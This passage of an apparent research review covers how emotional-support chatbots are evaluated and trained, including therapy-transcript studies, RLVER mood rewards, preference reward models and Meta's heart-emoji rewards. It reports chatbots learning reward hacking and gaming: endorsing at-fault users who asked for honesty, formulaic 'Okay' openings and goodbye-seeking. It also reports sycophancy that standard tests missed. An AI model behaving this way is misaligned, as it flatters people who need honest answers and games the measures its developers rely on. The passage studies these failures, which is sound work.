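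The correlation of 0.50 may be partly due to the model learning to recognise individual patients. An earlier study at the same clinic, *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling* (Lalk, Steinbrenner and colleagues, 2024), predicted symptoms from the topics that patients talked about. The correlation was 0.45 when sessions from the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, but fell to about 0.29 when every patient in the test data was new. For the topics that therapists talked about, it fell from 0.27 to 0.01.

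Predicting symptoms from the patient's identity alone gave a correlation of 0.79, because some patients had many more symptoms than others throughout treatment. A model that used individual words and word pairs reached 0.78, but it may have mostly identified patients by the names of their hobbies and relatives. The emotion study does not mention keeping each patient's sessions together when splitting the data, so its correlation of 0.50 could be too high for the same reason. The result for new patients is more relevant to a support chatbot, because its users are constantly changing.

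### Whether language changes before symptoms

If language changes before symptoms do, therapists could use emotion scores as an early warning. Eberhardt and colleagues estimated how the language of 29 patients changed during therapy and compared this with their condition afterwards, adjusting for their condition at the start. Patients whose language became more positive finished with less overall distress (a standardised coefficient of −0.38), less anxiety (−0.48) and healthier ways of managing emotion (0.52). Those whose language became more negative finished with more depression and anxiety.

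Five of the eight tests of this kind were statistically significant, more than expected by chance. But the researchers did not correct for running many tests, and some patients had only two transcribed sessions from which to estimate a trend. The standardised coefficient linking increasingly negative language to anxiety was 1.10. A value above 1 usually means that the predictors overlap heavily, and with 29 patients such an estimate could easily change in a new sample.

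The Talkspace data give stronger evidence about timing. In the later part of treatment, clients who wrote more negatively than usual in one three-week period tended to report worse symptoms than usual in the next, with coefficients of about −0.15. Symptoms almost never predicted later language. Vartiainen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they did not find the pattern in the first weeks of treatment, but the results were broadly similar in both groups of clients.

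This is a good argument for using scores to monitor clients. A therapist with 50 clients could first check on those whose messages have become more negative. But making someone's messages more positive would not necessarily prevent symptoms. Someone who loses a job may write about it immediately and become depressed a month later, and making the messages more cheerful would not undo the job loss.

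The same caution applies to the therapist's language. For some raters, it followed a client's symptoms at least as closely as the client's own language did. Vartiainen and colleagues think therapists probably just adapt their tone to the seriousness of what clients bring up. They also suggest that therapists might adopt a more optimistic tone, but their data support this only if the tone itself helps. Faust and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.02) between therapists' language and clients' distress. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for sounding optimistic might be copying a result of recovery rather than a cause, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

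### When distress accompanies progress

Patients' language can be more negative than usual in a useful therapy session. Eberhardt and colleagues asked patients whether they had engaged emotionally with their problems. When they had, their language was less positive (a correlation of −0.41) and more negative (0.32) than in their other sessions. When patients felt that they had gained understanding or become better able to cope, their language tended to be slightly more positive. Therapists want both kinds of session, but a reward for positive language would favour the second kind.

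Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, looked at what happens from one message to the next. They had language models rate about 2,000 hours of transcribed therapy with 37 clients. GPT-4o-mini rated the therapists' empathy and exploration (asking about the client's feelings and experiences), and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the emotions in 119,233 client utterances. The outcomes were what clients expressed in their next turn, in standardised units:

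| Therapist's previous turn | Personal disclosure | Sadness, fear, anxiety and depression | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More empathy | +0.086 | +0.118 | −0.037 |
| More exploration | +0.086 | +0.078 | −0.041 |

These associations are all small, and the largest, 0.118, corresponds to little more than 1% of the variance. Still, a reward based on the mood of the user's next message would slightly penalise two basic counselling skills. An honest answer to an exploratory question such as "Did she say why she didn't come?" may well be sad.

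The analysis did not account for how the client felt just before the therapist spoke, so it is unclear whether the therapist's empathy led clients to express more sadness. Therapists probably show more empathy to someone who is already crying, and that person will often still be sad a moment later. The study also did not measure symptoms, so it can't show whether clients who expressed more sadness recovered faster. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which clients who revealed their emotions were more likely to improve.

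Whether distress is productive seems to depend on what accompanies it. Lalk and colleagues, in their emotion study, cite work suggesting that strong emotional arousal can help if the client has a strong enough relationship with the therapist, and that a good therapist calms some clients and challenges others. Vartiainen and colleagues note that positive feelings during exposure therapy, in which clients face what they fear, may reduce distress at the time. But they also cite research on behavioural activation, a treatment that helps depressed people plan and do rewarding things. In that research, recovery depends more on consistent changes in behaviour than on brief improvements in mood. For the client who fears buses, continuing to ride may matter more than how the first ride feels.

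In both the Trier and Talkspace studies, clients whose language became more negative over weeks tended to do worse. A client who has a difficult session may still be recovering, but one whose language grows more negative for weeks usually is not. No study here tested whether the most distressing sessions were the ones that led to improvement, so the therapy records only partly support the idea that distress can be useful. They do suggest that a trend over weeks is a safer guide than the mood of a single message.

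### The working alliance

The best-established alternative to scoring mood is measuring the working alliance, which is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. A meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, cited in Lalk and colleagues' study of topics, found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and treatment outcome. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcome, no more than client language accounted for in distress at the California clinic. But the alliance figure pools many studies and relates to how treatment turned out, while the California figure relates to how distressed clients already were when a session began.

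The alliance is a reasonable candidate for measuring support quality because it covers more than whether the client likes the therapist. A client who enjoys every session but doesn't know what the therapy is for would have a strong bond with the therapist but poor agreement on goals. Whether the alliance causes recovery is less clear, since clients who are getting better may also start to think more highly of their therapist.

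Emotion scores are a poor substitute for patients' own ratings of the alliance. In the Trier transcripts, the 28 emotion scores predicted those ratings with a correlation of only 0.20. The alliance correlates with outcome at 0.28, so a score related to outcome only through the alliance would be expected to correlate with outcome at about 0.20 × 0.28, or 0.06. Eberhardt and colleagues found no reliable link between positive language and patients' ratings of the relationship after accounting for patients who shared a therapist.

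Some of the labels were also misleading. Curiosity contributed most to the alliance predictions, and it went with a worse alliance. Lalk and colleagues looked at the sentences labelled as curiosity and found that some expressed frustration or confusion, such as "And you're a psychologist, or what?"

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate rapport directly. Its ratings for one session were not associated with how much clients disclosed in the next (−0.003). The researchers point out that outside observers and clients often disagree about the alliance, and that clients' ratings predict outcomes better. A developer could ask users about the bond and agreement on goals instead of inferring them from the transcript, though a chatbot trained on users' answers could learn to influence those answers too.

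### Records of chatbot conversations

People can feel a bond with a chatbot too. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) describes University of Sussex research on feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a mental health support app. Users who felt emotionally close to the chatbot described positive changes such as more self-confidence and energy. Many called it a friend, companion or therapist. The researchers describe a loop in which users disclose something personal, feel grateful and safe from judgement, notice benefits and become closer to the app.

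This feedback shows that some users experience a chatbot as a relationship and believe that it helps them. It can't show how common that is among users, because people who gave up on the app may have left no feedback. It also can't show that closeness caused the benefits, because people who feel better may become fond of whatever they were using at the time, and enthusiastic commenters are likely to mention both the closeness and the benefits. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, warned of another possible loop, in which "dangerous perceptions" go unchallenged. Closeness could make that loop harder to leave. Emotional closeness also covers only the bond, which is one part of a working alliance.

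Anthropic's analysis of Claude covers far more conversations but has less information about each user. According to eWeek, it drew on 131,484 emotional conversations out of 4.5 million, or about 2.9%. Anthropic takes the slight rise in positive language during these conversations as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic researcher Miles McCain was more cautious, saying that the company could not claim lasting emotional benefits but that the absence of clear negative spirals was reassuring.

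That is a fair reading of the data, but a rise in positive language does not show why people sounded better. Anthropic also reports that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of counselling and coaching conversations, usually for safety reasons. Some users may have felt relieved because they understood their situation better, and others because Claude had agreed with them.

Without follow-up, the analysis also can't distinguish a person who felt better for ten minutes from one who felt better for a month. Even following up with Claude's users wouldn't show how they would have fared without Claude, which would require randomised trials.

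The most important limit of both the therapy and chat records is that nobody measured these correlations in a system trained to raise the score. The therapists were trying to help their clients, and the researchers scored the language afterwards. Training a chatbot on such a score would reward it for prompting empty phrases such as "sounds good", which Vartiainen and colleagues say count as positive even when the writer feels little.

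## What happens when chatbots are trained on simulated users' emotions

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots with RLVER, Wang and colleagues' method of using a simulated user's final mood score as the reward. They varied only the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The larger this share, the more often the trained chatbot told people that they were not at fault, even when they were at fault and had asked for an honest answer. When training included no such users, the same reward did not change how often the chatbot told people this.

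### Changing the mix of simulated users

Every simulated user in RLVER has a hidden intention. Zhang, Xie and colleagues count 24.6% of the users, or 123 of 500, as wanting to hear that they did nothing wrong. The same number want agreement or sincere praise, so "approval-seekers" seems a fair name for the group. The researchers trained chatbots on different mixes of these users, with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% approval-seekers.

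The chatbot cannot see users' intentions, but it could still earn the approval-seekers' rewards by working out from the conversation who wants approval and endorsing only them, or by endorsing everyone more readily. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory of hidden context predicts that a chatbot unable to tell users apart will learn some kind of average, but not whether it will still treat people who are at fault differently from people who are not.

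The researchers did ten training runs, three for each share except 12%, which had one. Each run started from Qwen2.5-7B, the same model Wang and colleagues started from, and lasted 100 steps. In each step, the chatbot had four conversations with each of 32 simulated users, all played by a newer Qwen3.6 model. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, but the researchers used a fixed scale instead, so a given difference in reward had the same weight in every run.

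The test required conflicts in which someone had already decided who was at fault. For *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment serves as the verdict. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top comment blamed the poster, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

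Zhang, Xie and colleagues used 500 posts with an at-fault verdict and 500 with a not-at-fault verdict. Each chatbot wrote one reply per post, and two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies. A reply counted as endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

The labels appear to be sound. Two university students who did not know the hypothesis labelled 150 of the replies and agreed at a kappa of 0.82. On the 132 replies where the students agreed about endorsement and criticism, the two models matched them 97% and 96% of the time. The models also rarely mistook warmth for endorsement. Of 52 warm replies that named the poster's fault, they labelled only seven as endorsement. Chi and colleagues' clinically trained raters agreed much less about endorsement (0.40), probably because they had to rate its strength and judge subtler forms of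 it.

### More endorsement, even for people who ask for honesty

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without approval-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of approval-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6's labels (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.1) and by 4.4 points according to Gemma-4's. Raising the share from zero to half therefore added about 16 to 22 points.

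The researchers then added a request for honesty to each post, such as "Please be honest with me: if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", but it made little difference. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% approval-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 12.7 points without the request and 11.1 points with it. By Gemma-4's labels, the rises were 16.0 and 15.0 points. The best estimate is that the request reduced the rise by 13%, but the confidence interval runs from −18% to 34%, so it may have reduced the rise by as much as a third or not at all. Asking for honesty had little effect even before training, when it lowered endorsement by less than 4 points.

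Results varied considerably between runs with the same mix. Among posters who asked for honesty, endorsement rose by 13.4 points in one run with RLVER's standard mix and by 6.4 in another. In two runs with 50% approval-seekers, it rose by 10.6 and 20.9 points. The share of approval-seekers therefore predicts the average outcome much better than the outcome for a developer who trains a single chatbot.

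A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose by about 18 to 22 points after only 30 training steps when 50% of the simulated users were approval-seekers. But one Llama run without approval-seekers also rose by 6 points, so the finding of no clear rise without them applies only to Qwen.

All these figures come from single replies to people who had asked strangers for a verdict. A counselling conversation lasts longer, and a chatbot that takes the user's side in its first reply might still ask a hard question in its third. The top comment on a Reddit post is also a rough guide to who was at fault, since commenters have heard only one side. Errors in the verdicts would make the chatbots look worse at telling the two groups apart, but they can't explain why endorsement rose with the share of approval-seekers, because every chatbot answered the same posts.

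### Telling cases apart and setting the bar

A chatbot might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it recognises fault as well as before but needs less reason to take someone's side. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It treats the chatbot as if it formed an impression of how blameless each poster is and endorsed those who seemed blameless enough to pass a threshold. It assumes that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for posters who are at fault and one with a higher average for those who are not.

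Here, a hit is the endorsement of a poster who was not at fault, and a false alarm is the endorsement of one who was. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The distance between the two curves is d′, and c is the bar's position relative to the midpoint between them. A lower c means the chatbot endorses more readily.

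Before training, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 61% of the not-at-fault posters and 34% of the at-fault ones. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41, d′ is 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69, and c is −½(0.28 − 0.41), or about 0.07. A c this close to zero means the bar was almost exactly halfway between the curves. The model distinguished the two groups modestly well. Given one post of each kind, a rater with a d′ of 0.69 would pick out the at-fault poster about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

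Raising the share of approval-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12, according to Qwen3.6's labels. The table compares the original model, with these changes applied, to a hypothetical chatbot that endorses more at-fault posters but no more of the others.

| | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | At-fault posters endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
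| Trained with 50% approval-seekers (calculated from the trend) | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Hypothetical loss of discrimination | 61% | 50% | 0.28 | −0.14 |

Training lowered the chatbot's decision threshold, but the chatbot still distinguished the two groups at least as well as before. Gemma-4's labels show the same pattern, with c falling by 0.69 and d′ rising by 0.06, and so do the replies to people who asked for honesty. A preregistered test of whether the change in d′ was negligible, meaning within 0.2 in either direction, failed in two of four comparisons because the confidence intervals extended slightly above +0.2, toward better discrimination. Each run produced only one pair of rates, so the researchers could not check the assumption that the curves are equally wide, and the small rise in d′ is weak evidence that discrimination improved.

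The lower bar also has benefits. On the table's figures, a chatbot trained with 50% approval-seekers would correctly endorse about 90 more of the 500 not-at-fault posters and wrongly endorse about 80 more of the 500 at-fault ones, raising its overall accuracy from 63.5% to about 64.5%. The extra endorsement could help someone who blames themselves for everything. But the bar fell because more of the simulated users liked approval, not because the reward accounted for these benefits and harms. It would presumably have fallen just as far if most people who talk to the chatbot were at fault.

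A similar shift occurs in people. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in human experiments, changing the payoffs moves the criterion without changing how well people perceive. Adding approval-seekers similarly changes the payoff for endorsement. But language models do not always follow the human pattern. The same paper found that changing a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, altered both its criterion and its discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. It reports that a developer's standing instructions affected how readily models refused more than how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones.

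### Distance from the original and other explanations

The runs without approval-seekers used the same mood reward, algorithm and number of steps, but the Qwen chatbot's endorsement did not increase. This shows that rewarding a chatbot for a simulated user's mood need not make it endorse people who are at fault.

The chatbots trained with more approval-seekers ended up further from the original model, so endorsement might increase with any large change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this by comparing versions at the same KL distance from the original. Those trained with more approval-seekers still endorsed more, while endorsement changed by at most 3 points in versions trained without them, at any distance. A developer who monitored only KL distance could not have distinguished changes that increased endorsement from those that didn't.

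In six further runs, three with no approval-seekers and three with 50%, the researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating from Qwen3.6. It rated each whole conversation from 1 to 10 without access to the user's hidden intention or mood score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the chatbots trained with 50% approval-seekers endorsed 13.1 points more than those trained with none. The gap had been 17.4 points with the emotion score as the reward.

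So a developer can't remove the problem just by replacing an emotion score with a general quality score. The quality score correlated at 0.76 with the emotion score, presumably because the rater could see in the conversation how pleased the user was, so it may have indirectly rewarded the chatbot for giving approval-seekers what they wanted.

The result also held with four new wordings of each request. The rise was much smaller with a third, more lenient judge, GLM-4-9B, at 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seekers. The chatbots were trained on Chinese conversations and tested on English posts, so their greater readiness to endorse carried over across languages.

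### Why users who wanted criticism did not prevent it

In RLVER's standard mix, 132 of the 500 characters want self-reflection or critical analysis, slightly more than want approval. Yet in Zhang, Xie and colleagues' training conversations, endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, so the two groups' effects did not cancel out.

Part of the reason is that it is hard to predict what a user wants from their opening message. Such predictions had a balanced accuracy of only 63%. GRPO also contributes, because it can reward a challenging reply only if the chatbot writes one. If the chatbot endorses the user in 71% of conversations, four independent attempts will all do so about 25% of the time, leaving no alternative for the user to reward. At 92%, this happens about 72% of the time. Users who want criticism therefore have less influence on training as endorsement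 becomes more common. Wang and colleagues' records fit this account, since analysis of the user's problem remained rare throughout their training.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also trained chatbots that were told what each user wanted, either in the developer's instructions or in the user's first message. These chatbots learned to treat users differently depending on that goal, as chatbots in earlier research on user feedback had done when they could see users' traits. When users wanted approval, the chatbots endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not the posters were at fault. When users wanted something else, the chatbots endorsed at-fault posters less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 points according to Qwen3.6's labels. The chatbots' endorsements still matched the verdicts no better than before training.

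This result may matter more as chatbots become better at reading people. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger chatbot, or one that remembers earlier conversations, might work out what a user wants without being told. It could then be honest with people who want honesty while telling everyone else what they hope to hear, though the experiment did not test this.

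The researchers tried penalties, but none reliably fixed the problem. Penalising endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis lowered endorsement in one run and raised it in another. Penalising endorsement of at-fault users eliminated it in one run, reduced it in a second and did not eliminate it in a third. The researchers did not test the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. They suggest that developers check the mix of simulated users or add some who reward being challenged. They also argue that a remedy should make the chatbot less ready to endorse users and need not teach it to recognise fault, because it can already distinguish at-fault users from others to some extent.

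### Tests that did not detect the change

The researchers also ran three standard tests that a developer might use to look for sycophancy or to measure empathy:

| Test | What it measures | Result for the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation measure from Cheng and colleagues' test, ELEPHANT | Whether replies offer reassurance and empathy | Between 8.4 points below and 1.8 points above the original models |
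| SycophancyEval | Mainly agreement with users' stated views on questions that have answers | Within about 4 points for Qwen; up 6 points on one part for Llama |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Emotional intelligence in role-play and analysis | 48 to 58, compared with 50.3 for the original Qwen model |

Over the same period, these chatbots' endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. The emotional validation measure did not show this change because it also counts most warm replies that tell people they were wrong as validating, which is reasonable for a measure of warmth. EQ-Bench 3 scores varied by about 4 points between otherwise identical runs and showed no pattern by share of approval-seekers, so leaving those users out of training did no harm that this test could detect.

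ELEPHANT also measures moral endorsement, which is how often a model tells at-fault posters that they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues found an average rate of 42% across eight models, ranging from 18% to 65%. This measure is very close to the one Zhang, Xie and colleagues used, so a developer who ran that part of the existing test before and after training would probably have noticed the rise. The newer study adds the request for honesty and a matching set of posts by people who were not at fault. Without the second set, nobody could tell whether a model had become more willing to clear posters in general or less able to distinguish who was at fault.

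### Models that developers have released

Zhang, Xie and colleagues then tested seven publicly available models that other researchers had trained for empathy. They excluded one because about a fifth of its replies broke off before the end. According to both judges, five of the other six endorsed posters more often than their original models did when the posters were at fault and had asked for honesty.

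The researchers had predicted that two of the six, RLVER's GRPO version and a model called MINT-4B, would show the effect, but the prediction failed. Endorsement rose for the RLVER model, by 3.1 points with one judge and 5.6 with the other. For MINT-4B, it fell by 0.4 points with Qwen3.6 as the judge and rose by 2.6 with Gemma-4.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) rewarded MINT using a model trained on more than 36,000 choices between counselling replies, rather than simulated users' moods. They added a bonus for varying the kind of support from one message to the next, because language models repeat a type of support, such as advice, in about half of consecutive messages, compared with about a quarter for human supporters. The different type of reward might explain why MINT-4B did not clearly change, but it can't be the whole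 explanation, because the smaller MINT-1.7B did endorse more often.

Endorsement rose most in Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64%. In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to imitate conversations written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning with scores from a language model that judged replies against written criteria. The increase may have come from the example conversations, the judge's scores or both. Comparing a released model with its original can show that endorsement increased, but the two differ in too many ways to identify the cause. No model's increase was limited to people who asked for approval.

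RLVER's large gains may have depended on the model that played the users. Its best chatbot scored 79.2 with DeepSeek-V3 playing them. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested an RLVER chatbot on SAGE's test, where the judge also plays the user, with three newer models as judges (*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*).

| Judge | SAGE's test: original | SAGE's test: RLVER | EQ-Bench 3: original | EQ-Bench 3: RLVER |
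|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 |

The chatbot also did much better than the original with models from other companies, so it had clearly learned more than how to score well with DeepSeek-V3. But its scores were well below 79.2, and the improvement almost disappeared on EMPA, a different kind of test that tracks three kinds of need for empathy. There, it beat the original with DeepSeek as judge but scored slightly lower than the original with the other two judges. Kardia-R1 scored well below its original model on EQ-Bench 3 with all three judges.

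A different reward did better in the same training setup. Instead of using the simulated user's mood, Huang and colleagues had a language model write new scoring criteria for each point in a conversation, so that comfort might count most at first and help with next steps later. They trained the model that wrote the criteria partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. The chatbot trained with this reward scored between 91 and 99 on SAGE's test and between 38 and 60 on EQ-Bench 3, higher than RLVER with every judge. This suggests that training in simulated conversations can improve results elsewhere if the reward is good enough. It does not rule out that the chatbot became more willing to endorse what users say, a change that EQ-Bench 3 failed to detect in Zhang, Xie and colleagues' chatbots.

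### Adversarial users

Most of SAGE's simulated users are cooperative, but real people may distort what the chatbot said, become angrier or demand unconditional agreement. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) built six types of adversarial conversation around such behaviour, with scoring rules that penalise formulaic replies. They tested two RLVER models and two untrained Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning. The test comprised 480 conversations across these eight conditions, with matching scenarios.

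The RLVER model trained with PPO and reasoning ended with an average score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. These results show that RLVER's gains do not depend on polite, cooperative users. However, the untrained model's score is surprisingly high, given that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13.3 out of 100 on SAGE's ordinary test. The two scales may differ, or these adversarial users may have been easier to satisfy than their descriptions suggest.

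Deeraj S K and colleagues also distinguished between improving a user's emotional state and tracking it. Suppose the woman with the sister begins angry and becomes ashamed when she admits that she never asked why her sister didn't come. A chatbot that tracks her emotions would respond to the shame, while one that is kind in every message might raise her mood without acknowledging the change. Mood scores rose with training, but the Emotional Consistency Score, which measures tracking, was nearly the same for the trained model and the untrained 7B model, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.650). With about 60 conversations per condition, the test could have missed a small improvement.

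The researchers caution that this gap describes how the chatbots behave with this family of simulated users and is not evidence about internal understanding or readiness for clinical use. The final score is also ambiguous for users who demand agreement, because a chatbot can satisfy them by giving in. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that the audit did not measure whether the chatbots endorsed people who were at fault. In their own test, the released RLVER model trained with PPO and reasoning endorsed such people more often than the original model did before this training, so some of its success with demanding users may have come from agreeing with them.

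## What happens when chatbots are trained on preferences, reactions and warmth

A developer who doubts that simulated users react as people do can train a chatbot on human judgments instead. But a chatbot trained on counsellors' preferences can still get worse, even though counsellors are presumably the best judges of counselling. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Sword Health, a digital health company. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples, based on clinical psychologists' annotations, to predict which reply a psychologist would prefer. It was right about 78% of the time on a separate test set.

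The researchers then trained a chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model. They started from a version of Qwen3.5 that they had already adapted for clinical conversations, and trained it for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO. In each step, the chatbot wrote 16 possible replies to each of 32 real conversations.

Baldo and colleagues tracked progress with MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by the last step, much as Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves would predict. The table compares the best version with the average over the last quarter of training. The final column gives the same average for a second chatbot, trained with a remedy called Dynalize.

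| MindEval criterion | Preferences only: best version | Preferences only: late training | Dynalize: late training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
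| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

About half of the overall decline came from communication quality, which drops when replies are formulaic or repetitive. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A single "Okay" does no harm, and a psychologist choosing between two replies might prefer the one that has it. But the reward model scored one reply at a time, so it couldn't penalize the chatbot for using the same opening everywhere. The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model to write short stories, almost all of which came to contain the word "galactic".

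The other half of the decline is more worrying because it includes assessment and the therapeutic relationship. In one example, a person whose grandfather is ill says all they can do is pray. The chatbot trained only on preferences answers "Okay, I hear you", praises prayer, lists the person's worries back to them, and asks whether they want to keep going or talk about something else. Counsellors do most of these things at times, but together they make this reply avoid the subject. The Dynalize chatbot instead asks what the person prays for when they think about their grandfather.

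MindEval is an automated benchmark, so the decline might reflect flaws in the benchmark. The language model GLM 5.2 both played the patients and judged the conversations, whereas the official version uses Claude models, so earlier comparisons with psychologists may not apply. Scores from two other language models that judged the same conversations also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36, so one judge's bias can't explain the decline. But all the patients were simulated, and Baldo and colleagues report no ratings of the trained chatbots by psychologists.

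### Penalties written during training

Dynalize keeps the reward model but subtracts points for bad habits that emerge during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above average, since training is about to make those replies more common. If it finds the same flaw in replies to at least two different conversations, it writes a penalty, and a second check discards the penalty if an existing one already covers that flaw. A smaller language model then checks every new reply against the current list. The reward is:

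Reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties totalling 1.0, while a plainer reply scores 0.9 and triggers none. Their rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, so training now favours the plainer reply. As the chatbot changes, the system drops a penalty from the list once none of the replies it checks trigger it.

At first, "Okay" spread with Dynalize just as it had without the system. At step 47, Dynalize added a penalty for conversational filler before a question, and "Okay" became less common. MindEval scores peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies from the chatbot trained only on preferences showed at least one of the 20 behaviours on Dynalize's list. Its replies averaged more than four of these behaviours each, compared with fewer than two for the Dynalize chatbot. These results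 come from one training run with penalties and one without, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the training data. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When they trained a chatbot on it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and most of its bad habits were new. This is discouraging for developers who hope to fix a score by patching its known faults, but it doesn't fully test the repeated human feedback that Gao and colleagues recommend, because the new pairs came from automated penalties.

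Longer conversations did not prevent the problem either. In another experiment, the chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones included in its input. Any repetition was therefore detectable, but MindEval scores still fell while the reward model's score rose.

The penalties also reflect opinions about counselling that no clinician in the study checked. One penalises replies that introduce an observation with a phrase such as "tell me if this misses the mark", although a counsellor might phrase an interpretation tentatively on purpose. Another, used in the longer conversations, penalises openings that reassure or validate before moving on. A developer who adopted it could suppress emotional validation that people need.

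None of the 20 penalties concerns endorsement of a person's account. This is only weak evidence that endorsement did not increase, because Dynalize can penalise only what a language model detects in small samples of replies. Lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed endorsement even when they were looking for it.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Users' reactions are much cheaper to collect than psychologists' preferences, and they come from the people a chatbot is meant to help. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta's AI chatbot, partly because it was correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Continued use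 is a natural goal for a company, but it is not the same as wellbeing, since a lonely person might return often without becoming less lonely.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. This is excellent evidence that the score is valid, but only as a predictor of hearts.

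They then trained two chatbots with rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a different weight in each, and compared them with a chatbot trained without the heart reward. Real users sent each chatbot at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
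| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but the connection between hearts and good replies weakened. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbots learned to say goodbye, and in one example, a chatbot answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

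Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user said that their day was going badly, the original chatbot ended its reply with "What's on your mind?" The trained one said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. The original reply gives the person more reason to continue. With a trained chatbot, the woman whose sister skipped her birthday dinner might get a kind farewell instead of being asked whether she knows why her sister didn't come.

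An average mood score would have the opposite effect, since it rewards a chatbot for prolonging a pleasant chat. The direction of the distortion depends partly on when people give the signal. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 280 more hearts per million messages and doesn't show how the other users felt.

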